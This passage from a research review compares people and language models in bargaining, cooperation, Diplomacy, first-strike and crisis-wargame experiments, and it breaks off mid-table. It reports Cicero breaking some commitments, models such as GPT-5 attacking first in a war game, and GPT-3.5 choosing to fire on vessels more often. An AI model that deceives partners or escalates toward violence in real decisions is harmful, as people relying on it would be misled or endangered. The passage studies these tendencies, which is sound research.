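Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built a game around secrets of this kind. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each player makes three proposals. The other two reply simultaneously, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to trade. Each player's score is the increase in the value of their chips.

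Suppose A values a red chip at 30 cents and B values it at 80 cents. If A gives B six red chips, the two together gain six times 50 cents, or $3. How they split the $3 depends on how many green chips B gives A in return.

| A gives six red chips for | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 green chips | $0.20 | $2.80 |
| 6 green chips | $1.20 | $1.80 |
| 9 green chips | $2.70 | $0.30 |

A would like nine green chips but doesn't know how much B values a red chip. If B valued a red chip at only 60 cents, B would accept either of the first two offers and reject the third.

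Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people online in the United States, who played 144 games with one another using chips of two, three or four colours and received their gains in cash. The researchers then gave the same chips and values to groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro (both models date from May 2024) or of Bayesian agents.

The Bayesian agents are programs written for this game alone. Each assigns a probability to each of the values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain from the trade multiplied by the probability that someone will accept. After every reply, it rules out the values that would have led to a different reply. It assumes that the others accept any trade that gives them an immediate gain, which was true of the copies it played with but might not be of people.

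Qian and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible if the players had known one another's values and nobody had ended up worse off. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 per cent, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o both reached between 54 and 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42 and 45. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62 per cent and people 59. A longer prompt, which had the models draft several proposals and pick one, made little difference.

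People and GPT-4o reached those similar totals by trading very differently. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, as in the middle row of the table. The models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have earned them little or lost them money. Other copies usually accepted these proposals. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players frequently refused.

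The example shows how such different styles can produce the same total. The trade creates the same $3 at all three prices, so a group gains as much from a generous proposal as from a tough one, provided somebody accepts it. When one copy of GPT-4o gave too much away, another copy received it. The group total doesn't show how GPT-4o would do against a tougher opponent, and Qian and colleagues warn that such an opponent could exploit the model.

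The models' readiness to agree also hurt them within their own groups, because an early trade can prevent a better one later. In one game that Qian and colleagues describe, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. The next offer, ten blue for ten red, would have been worth $2, but the player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often lost later opportunities in this way.

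The human pattern is hard to interpret. Swapping equal numbers of chips seems fair, and some participants said they had aimed to be fair, but in the example it gives B 50% more than A. People may also have chosen equal swaps because they are the easiest trades to work out. Qian and colleagues suspect that training on helpful conversations makes the models concede, but they did not test this. They also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

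### Taking turns

Akata and colleagues first had models from 2023 and earlier (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) play games with each other, and then had people play with models. Their coordination game, traditionally called the battle of the sexes, is a simple form of bargaining. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

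People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, which earns each of them 8.5 points a round. Against a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 instead chose its own favourite in all ten rounds. The players matched in only five, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round. Changing the labels, the story or the payoffs did not help.

GPT-4 could recognise the pattern, however. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, or from the third when it read the same game as an outside observer. So they changed the prompt to ask for a prediction before a choice, and GPT-4 began taking turns in round five.

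They then tested both versions on 195 people, each of whom played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants knew the other player might be a person or a machine, but it was always GPT-4. Those who played the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with this version and scores did not differ. People were also more likely to think this version was human. Since no two people played each other, the experiment cannot show whether either version coordinated as well as a person would have.

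GPT-4 was also stubborn in the prisoner's dilemma. After a program defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again unless the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

### What people expect of a model

People who know they are playing against a model have to guess what it will do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied those guesses with 72 students in Edinburgh in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. In the game, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If the others choose 50 on average, a number around 30 is a good choice. If the others have worked that out too, a lower number is better, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the game's Nash equilibrium.

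The students chose 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4 to 15 per cent (11 people). Six of the 11 explained that a model could reason its way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that all three players would share the prize.

Both groups were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which had each chosen 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50. In a game where overrating an opponent leads to bad choices, the same mistake could lower their payoffs.

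The shift may be partly due to practice, since every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had played several versions of the game before this one. The averages in those sessions differed by only 4 points, which could be chance, but students still chose zero about three times as often against the models as against people.

### Fair, selfish and cooperative partners

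Earlier research found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap known as the machine penalty. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether this gap depends on how the machine behaves. They recruited 1,152 students in China, some of whom played with each other and the rest with GPT-4. Each student played ten one-round prisoner's dilemma games, each with a new partner. Players got 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, the partners sent each other two messages.

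GPT-4 played one of three roles. The cooperative version was instructed to care about its partner's payoff as well as its own, the selfish version to care only about its own, and the fair version to care about both but give its own some priority. Almost every message from all three promised cooperation. The cooperative version kept its promises, the fair version occasionally broke one, and the selfish version often did.

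In half of the conditions, the students knew whether they were playing with people or with "intelligent machines". In these conditions, students cooperated 17 percentage points less often with the cooperative version than students in human pairs did with each other, and 27 points less often with the selfish version. The gap for the fair version was 4 points, which could be due to chance.

Students saw after each round that their partners had broken their word, which is enough to explain the low rate with the selfish version without any special attitude to machines. More surprisingly, students often took advantage of the cooperative version, which they rated as far more trustworthy than human partners but less intelligent. Defecting against a partner who is sure to cooperate earns an extra 10 points at no risk.

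The fair version was harder to exploit than the cooperative one. In simulations without messages, the fair version cooperated 41 per cent of the time with a program that always defected, while the cooperative version did so 95 per cent of the time. With a program that always cooperated, the fair version cooperated 96 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that students cooperated most with models that broke a few promises. Most of that pattern comes from comparing the three roles, which differed in other ways too, so it is poor evidence that breaking promises increases cooperation.

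The main result also relies on comparing students in different cities, which is a weakness. The human pairs who knew their partners were human played in Kunming, while the students who knowingly played with the fair version were in Xi'an. Some of the similarity between those groups could therefore come from differences between the students. The conditions in which students did not know what their partners were give some reassurance, because the human pairs and the fair version's partners were both in Xi'an and their cooperation rates differed by only 2 points.

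### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

The most recent of these experiments, from March 2026, is also the closest to ordinary haggling. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer, the second can refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first can refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal cuts the first player's points to 60 per cent of their previous value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

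Backward induction gives the opening offer that a purely self-interested player would make:

- In the last stage, the second player would accept almost nothing, so the first would keep nearly all 100 points. After two delays they are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
- In the middle stage, the second player has to offer 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
- In the first stage, an offer of 16 is therefore enough.

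Almost nobody offered so little. GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. People's offers varied more and depended on who would receive them.

The experiment had three versions, with 26 participants in each. People bargained with people, with GPT-5.4, or with GPT-5.4 under a rule that could turn the model's points into another participant's pay.

| | With a person | With GPT-5.4 | With GPT-5.4, a person may benefit |
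|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits, out of 130 offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |

People offered the model less than they offered one another. The chance that someone might benefit did not make them more generous, but it did make them more willing to accept a low offer. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position encourages people to keep more for themselves regardless of who might benefit, whereas refusing an offer visibly takes money away from somebody. The 130 offers in each column came from only 26 people, so they are weaker evidence than 130 independent offers would be.

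People were about as likely to accept a low offer from the model as from a person, but in the last five rounds they accepted low offers from people less often than from the model. Fu and colleagues think that participants came to see a person's low offer as deliberately unfair and a model's as blameless. They also cite an earlier experiment with a repeated ultimatum game in which people rejected low offers from an AI system more often than those from people.

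GPT-5.4 refused low offers too. It rejected 41 opening offers, and 40 of its counteroffers would have earned it less than the offer it had turned down. Its average counteroffer would have given it about 42 points, worth 17 after the delay. When people do this, economists usually take it as a sign that people will accept a loss to punish unfairness. A model could equally be copying a pattern learned from text about people, or failing to account for the delay.

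### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to statecraft than any of these. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever holds a majority wins. Before each turn they negotiate in private, making promises that are not binding, and then all submit their orders at once. Only one player can win, but nobody gets far without allies, so players form alliances and eventually break them.

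In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a planning program, which worked out moves, with a language model, which wrote messages to go with them. The result showed that the combination could win, but did not show how much the negotiating had contributed.

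*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated that question in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more supply centres than people did when playing each of the seven powers, by margins ranging from almost nothing as Italy to nearly seven centres as Austria.

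To measure how much messages helped, the researchers had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the senders wrote freely, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Those that discussed only moves did best of the three, but they gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random messages, a difference that could be chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres.

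In the games with people, players recorded their planned moves before negotiating. Wongkamjan and colleagues treated a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in their plan. They also counted broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move but did not make it.

| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
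|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's plans. The figures for broken commitments are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. The results suggest that Cicero won by choosing better moves, and that persuasion and deceit helped it little.

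Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the tactics in a large set of recorded human games. Players who used more of any of eight tactics, from discussing moves to paying compliments, tended to gain more supply centres in the same year. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 or less, and players who are doing well may simply have more to negotiate about. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people until the researchers trained them on human messages, but no people played against the models in this study.

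*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had 16 newer models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, play whole games and scored them on how long they survived, how much territory they held and how quickly they won. It too had no human opponents, so Cicero's games remain the best evidence in this report on negotiation between people and machines, though Cicero is built differently from the newer models.

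*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports expert players' observations on Cicero and on Diplodocus, a Meta program from the same year as Cicero that plays Diplomacy without messages. People playing that version use moves to signal their intentions. Diplodocus once moved into an Austrian home centre early in the game, which experienced players would often take as an act of war. It also abandoned areas that people would consider vital, to seize others that were easier to defend. One expert thought that people could improve their average results by copying it, but disliked the risk of throwing away a good position. People may also mistake the moves of a program that wins this way for signals.

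### The model's behaviour and the machine label

Some of these differences clearly lie in the models. GPT-4o made its lopsided chip trades with copies of itself, and GPT-4 failed to take turns with a simple program, so human attitudes played no part in either result. GPT-4 also coordinated better with people when only its prompt was changed, and participants in both groups had received the same information about their partner.

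Other differences come from how people behave. GPT-5.4 made practically the same opening offers whether or not a person might benefit from its points, but people's acceptance of low offers rose from 86 to 98 per cent. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, provide the clearest example, because their participants had no machine partner. They told participants, who could not use AI themselves, that other members of their group might consult it before deciding. The participants contributed less in a public goods game, made less effort in a game where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, and expected less of the others. The share of people willing to cooperate if others did so hardly changed, which suggests that mainly their expectations changed.

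People playing Diplomacy were similarly distrustful of the model Cicero. They suspected lies in 14 per cent of its messages, against 7 per cent of messages from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments than they did. By their own account, they also lied to Cicero more often, in about 5 per cent of their messages, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to people. They knew from the start that a machine was playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero.

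That distrust makes it hard to tell why Cicero was weak at persuading people. Its messages may have been unconvincing, or people may have discounted them because of who sent them. People's low success rate in persuading Cicero is easier to explain, since Cicero kept to its plans.

The machine penalty has the same difficulty. When Wang and colleagues' students did not know whether their partners were people or machines, the gap between human pairs and the cooperative version of GPT-4 shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap for the selfish version shrank from 27 to 13. Knowing that a partner is a machine seems to account for much of the penalty, although different students took part in the two sets of conditions. But no student knowingly played with a person who always cooperated. People might exploit such a person as readily as they exploit a machine. Testing this would require an experiment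 in which a person follows the cooperative model's script.

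## How coercion differs from a prisoner's dilemma

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what an opponent does. A state that refuses a demand may be attacked, whereas a buyer who refuses a price loses only the deal. The American economist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into two kinds. Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from acting, for instance by threatening to retaliate against an invasion. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in the 1960s, aims to make an opponent act, for instance by withdrawing its troops.

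The prisoner's dilemma leaves out most of what makes threats work. The players choose simultaneously, so neither can make a choice depend on the other's. Repeating the game allows a limited kind of threat, because a player can punish a defection by defecting in the next round. But the punisher gives up little, since defecting also earns more points in that round. Carrying out a military threat, however, usually hurts the state that made it, so the opponent has reason to doubt the threat. The state therefore has reason to commit itself in advance, perhaps by stationing troops where an invader would have to fight them.

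Both players in a prisoner's dilemma also know each other's payoffs. In a crisis, each government knows its own resolve, meaning how much it would bear for what is at stake, but can only guess at the other's. After a defection, both players can still respond in the next round, whereas a war can leave one side unable to respond.

According to a passage quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if the enemy also believes a promise that it will be spared if it complies. If one state could disarm another in a surprise attack, the second may doubt that promise and strike first.

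### The bargaining range

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. Fearon (1995) modeled this in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would do damage worth 0.1 to A and 0.15 to B.

- A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so A prefers any split that gives it more than 0.5.
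- B expects 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 from war, so B prefers any split that gives A less than 0.75.

Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If *p* is A's chance of winning, the range runs from *p* minus A's costs of war to *p* plus B's, so its width is the sum of the two costs. Strengthening A's army moves the range in A's favour but doesn't make it narrower.

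In the model, coercion can also succeed without fighting. If A knows B's costs and can seize land before B reacts, A takes almost 0.75, and B does better by giving way than by fighting. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a state that cares little about the territory has high costs even if few of its soldiers would die.

Fearon assumes that states don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. When a prize seems indivisible, as a throne does, he thinks states could usually still reach a deal through payments, concessions on other issues or a lottery. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

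### Why states fight anyway

If there is a deal that both states prefer to war, something must stop them from finding it or keeping it. One obstacle is private information that states have a motive to misrepresent. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would reduce B's payoff by 0.15 or by only 0.05. A can safely demand 0.65, which B would accept in either case. A can also demand 0.75, but B will fight if the reduction is only 0.05. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the reduction is 0.15, and A's own payoff from war is 0.5, demanding 0.75 is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 on average. That is slightly more than 0.65, so a rational A accepts a 30 per cent risk of a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

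B can't remove the risk by saying how much a war would hurt it, because it would claim to be tough whatever the truth was. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster, and the warning had little effect on them. To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself make war more likely.

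States may also disagree about who would win. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. If Japan had corrected the Russians by explaining its plans, those plans would have been less likely to work.

The other main obstacle is commitment. Two states may know everything about each other and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, for example when attacking first gives a military advantage. The table uses the costs from the first example and shows how disagreement and first-strike advantages affect the bargaining range.

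| Situation | A wants at least | B will concede at most |
|---|---|---|
| Both expect A to win with probability 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A puts its own chance at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A's chance is 0.7 if A strikes first, 0.5 if B does | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| A's chance is 0.75 if A strikes first, 0.45 if B does | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the last row, at least one side gains by attacking, no matter how the stakes are split. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range, which makes the other obstacles harder to overcome.

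A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose the territory yields 1 every year, each state values next year's yield at 90 per cent of this year's, and the winner of a war keeps the territory for good. A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 next year and stay there. If B fights now, it expects 3.85 in total. If B waits, it gets at most 2.67, even if A gives it the entire first year's yield, because a stronger A will demand more than four fifths of the yield in every later year. A would gain from a binding promise to demand less, but nobody can enforce one.

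### The security dilemma

In these examples both states want more territory. A security dilemma can arise even when both players prefer peace, because fear of attack gives each a reason to arm or strike first. Schelling's example was an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Even if neither wants to shoot, each may do so for fear that the other will.

The stag hunt models this kind of fear. If attacking replaces hunting a hare, then under the points given earlier, attacking is worthwhile only if a player thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to attack.

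*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three sources of such fear. A state may not know what its rival wants, may misread what its rival did, or may not know how its rival interpreted the state's own actions. Athens, for example, might expand its navy to preserve the balance of power and assume that Sparta understands this, while Sparta sees preparations for war.

Fearon objects that fear alone doesn't explain war, since two peaceful states have good reason to reassure each other. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a debate among theorists over whether they can. One side holds that states must assume the worst about each other. The other holds that a peaceful state can always find a gesture risky enough to be believed but not too risky to make.

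### Models that can attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested language models in a game where every player chooses in each period to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst: attacking while the other player does nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other player attacks.

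Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but its outcomes are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking leaves a player better off even against a peaceful opponent. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether a model attacked from fear or for gain.

The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and two that the paper calls only Sonnet and Gemini. Each model played 20 games against copies of itself under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games. There were no human players. In the baseline, two players were told that the number of periods was unknown, though the program stopped after ten. In the other three conditions, a third player joined, the models were told that there were exactly ten periods, or they could send public messages. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war.

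| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| Three players | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81.3 |
| Known end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

The average of 65 per cent describes none of the four models well. The changes between conditions are more consistent across the models, since none moved against the general trend. Of the 231 wars, 203 started in the first period.

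A third player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive, because a single attack is enough to start one. The models also became more aggressive, with the share of players who attacked rising from 49 per cent in the baseline to 62 per cent with three players.

In Chupilkin's games, the whole effect of messages appeared in the first period, before the models could read what the other player had written. War broke out in that period in 51 baseline games and 33 games with messages, and each condition had one more war afterwards. The models were apparently responding to the prospect of communication, or to the different prompt, rather than to the content of the messages. Chupilkin attributes the effect to that content, which included pledges of restraint and, in one game, a proposal by GPT-5 that neither side should attack without announcing it a round ahead.

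The models' written reasons suggest why they chose differently. In the baseline, GPT-5 wrote that attacking would guarantee avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet gave testing whether cooperation could last as its reason. Chupilkin classed 51 per cent of the baseline explanations as arguments for cooperating while the end was unknown, and 28 per cent as arguments for caution or pre-emption. These figures overstate how often the models favoured cooperation, because a game without war produced 20 explanations, while a game with war in the first period produced only two.

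### When waiting pays

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. In Chupilkin's game, an attack ends play, so no later retaliation can deter it. An attacker can still lose the benefits of continued peace, but how much that matters depends on payoffs that the prompt did not include.

With the usual points, waiting earns 3 points per period. If the opponent will never attack and the chance of another period is always *p*, a player who keeps waiting can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. If attacking earns 5 points and nothing afterwards, waiting is better whenever *p* is above 40 per cent. At 90 per cent, waiting earns an expected 30 points and attacking earns 5.

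Suppose the victor keeps collecting 5 points in every later period. Attacking is then worth 5/(1 − *p*), which is more than waiting is worth, however long the game is likely to last. Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't restrain them, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate in a later round.

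Fear changes the calculation as well. Let *q* be the chance that the other player attacks in the first period, and suppose that otherwise it never will. If a war brings no further points, then:

- waiting earns (1 − *q*) × 3/(1 − *p*)
- attacking earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*)

When *p* is 90 per cent, waiting is better unless the player is at least 96 per cent sure of an attack. If a player who is attacked loses 100 points instead of scoring zero, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

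All these payoffs fit the ranking in the prompt, so the results can't show whether GPT-5 attacked too readily or Sonnet was too trusting. Chupilkin deliberately left out numbers so that the results would not depend on an arbitrary scale, but without them there is no correct choice to judge the models against.

The ranking also does not determine what a player should do when both players know which period is last. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known end, backward induction predicts defection in every period, whatever the exact points. Here, a player who attacks early gives up the peaceful periods that would have followed. Suppose a lone attacker gets 5, peace earns 4, mutual attack 2 and being attacked 0. Both players should attack in period ten, the last. In period nine, a player who expects the other to wait earns 4 + 2 = 6 by waiting and only 5 by attacking, so peace can last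 until the final period. With the usual points of 3 for peace and 1 for mutual attack, waiting in period nine earns only 3 + 1 = 4, so the player should attack then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

GPT-5 and Gemini wrote that backward induction favoured attacking from the start, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end had a war in period one. Only one war began in period ten. By contrast, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round in Pal and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The two prompts differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Chupilkin's uses the word "attack", gives no points and ends the game after one attack.

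### People with a first strike

People also strike first, even when it earns them no money. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses all earnings so far, earns far less from then on and can't strike back. The attacker gains only safety from being struck. Abbink and de Haan found no sign of pure nastiness, but participants feared it in others. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that this fear led up to 80 per cent of participants to strike, though trust could also build peaceful relations.

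*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) used a simpler game that isolates fear. Two players each had 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If nobody pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half the participants pressed. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, one person in 26 pressed it.

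*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the experiment with 176 students, but reduced the starting sum to 1,000 yen and the damage to 500 yen. Only 19 per cent pressed the button. The rate was the same whether the other player was in the participant's own group or another, though the groups were based only on a preference for Klee or Kandinsky.

The payoffs help to explain the drop. If both players were equally fast, pressing made financial sense in the first version for anyone who saw more than an 18 per cent chance that the other would press. In the second version the threshold was 33 per cent. Enough people pressed in the first version to make pressing the better choice on average, but too few did in the second.

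Retaliation becomes possible again when a first strike can't disarm its victim. Abbink, Dong and Huang let players buy "rockets" over 12 rounds. A player with more rockets could ruin the other safely, but a strike between equals ruined both. When one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal, strikes became far more common. Strikes were much rarer when players couldn't see how many rockets the other had, although they bought about the same number.

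### Threats and bargaining between people

The strike games contain no demands. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, studied threats directly. In their game, a defender faces eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decides whether to enter, and the defender then fights or gives way. One defender in three is strong and earns more by fighting. The rest earn more by giving way, but may fight early challengers to discourage later ones. Challengers don't know which kind of defender they face.

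In the second half of the experiment, defenders could tell each challenger privately whether they would fight. Messages were free, and later challengers did not see them. Without messages, 83 per cent of first challengers entered, compared with 38 per cent after a threat. In theory, threats should have no effect, because weak defenders have as much reason to make them as strong ones. The effect of threats had faded by the third challenger, who could see how the defender had treated earlier ones.

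Threats also affected the people who made them. Weak defenders fought their first challenger more often after threatening to, although there was no penalty for backing down. Everyone played without messages first, so practice may explain part of both changes. Tingley and Walter suggest that either defenders who make threats understand the game, or people like to be consistent. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers another explanation, that anger depends on what people expected to receive. In its experiment, threats also deterred people and made costly punishment more frequent.

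Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, tested Fearon's two main explanations for war with human players. The commitment problem made war much more frequent, and ways of enforcing agreements made it less frequent. Private information had no significant effect, though one null result doesn't rule out an effect in other crises. Quek's players also used costly threats much as theory predicts, but the people who received them did not respond as predicted. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive war when the rising side made a large enough first offer.

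None of these experiments had both people and models as players. Chupilkin's war rates can't be compared with people's attack rates in the strike games, because Chupilkin's prompt ranked an unprovoked attack as the best outcome, while people in the strike games paid to attack and gained only protection. Simunovic and colleagues' game would be a better test for both people and models if the players chose simultaneously instead of racing to press a button. A version in which only the model could attack would then show how much of its aggression depends on the threat it faces.

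## Crisis wargames played by experts and by models

In a wargame, players take charge of a state or a military force in an invented crisis. An organiser describes the situation, the players discuss it and give orders, and an umpire decides what happens as a result. The next stage starts from the new situation. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a wargame can include explicit threats, unreliable intelligence and dozens of possible actions.

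*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes wargames used for teaching from those used for research. Researchers may run a game once or twice to explore a new problem, or have many groups play it so they can compare the results. Strategists have relied on such games especially to study nuclear war, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

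### Games without points

In a game with fixed payoffs, researchers can work out the best reply to any opponent and measure how far a player departs from it. Most wargames have no fixed payoffs, so players decide for themselves how much a ship, an ally or a reputation is worth. They also bring the habits of their professions. A wargame can therefore show that two groups choose differently, but usually not which group is making a mistake. Researchers also have to judge which actions count as aggressive.

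The umpire's judgement matters too, because it replaces the payoff table. Language models can speed up umpiring. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, describes seminars in which people played and a model helped decide the outcomes. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sees a danger when models both play and umpire, because their text then determines what a state attempts and whether it succeeds. Matlin argues that no wargame involving language models should inform policy until its users have made a case for its safety that others can audit.

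Panda and Reddie go further and argue that a game played only by models is not a wargame. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, and think the players' reasons, which come out in the discussion afterwards, matter as much as their choices. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reply that models will increasingly help to make strategic decisions, so researchers should study the models' decisions in the same way. Both sides agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. To compare people with models, researchers need both to play the same game.

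### A carrier group near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of this kind. Its 214 human players had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and formed 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Some accounts of the study give smaller numbers because the conference version covers only 107 experts in 21 teams and leaves out GPT-4o.

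The game takes place in 2026. Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait, and one boat fires on a helicopter without hitting anyone. Each team plays a committee of senior officials advising the US president, whose priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

In the first move, the team recommends when the ships may fire. It can select any of seven options, from holding fire at all costs to shooting at nearby Chinese vessels. Three of the options concern a new AI defence system, which can choose targets and fire by itself, choose targets but leave the firing to a person, or leave both to people. The researchers varied the system's stated accuracy (70–85 or 95–99 per cent) and the crew's training.

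In the second move, the president has switched the system to automatic regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese militia members. Some teams learn that China is moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others learn that it is protesting but calling for calm. Each team then chooses from 14 responses, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion.

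China follows a script, and a team's first move has no effect on the second. The game therefore shows what teams recommend at two points in a crisis, but not whether those recommendations would have made the crisis better or worse.

One copy of a model simulated each team of six. The prompt contained the experts' briefing, a description of each player's background, and an instruction to behave as much like human players as possible. The model wrote about 1,050 words of discussion for each move before giving the team's choices. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison, ten for each combination of accuracy, training and Chinese response. These results measure how well the models imitated a committee of experts, and a model asked for its own advice might choose differently.

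### Where experts and models agreed

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the experts and each model selected each of the 21 actions. The difference from the experts was not statistically significant on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The experts and all three models changed their choices depending on China's response, but the stated accuracy of the AI weapon had no significant effect on any of them.

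These counts measure agreement only roughly. A difference can fail to reach significance because it is small or because there were too few games to detect it. The counts also give opening fire the same weight as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it chose to fire at Chinese vessels about 23 percentage points more often than either of the newer models.

The table shows the main actions that each model chose more often than the experts did.

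| | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
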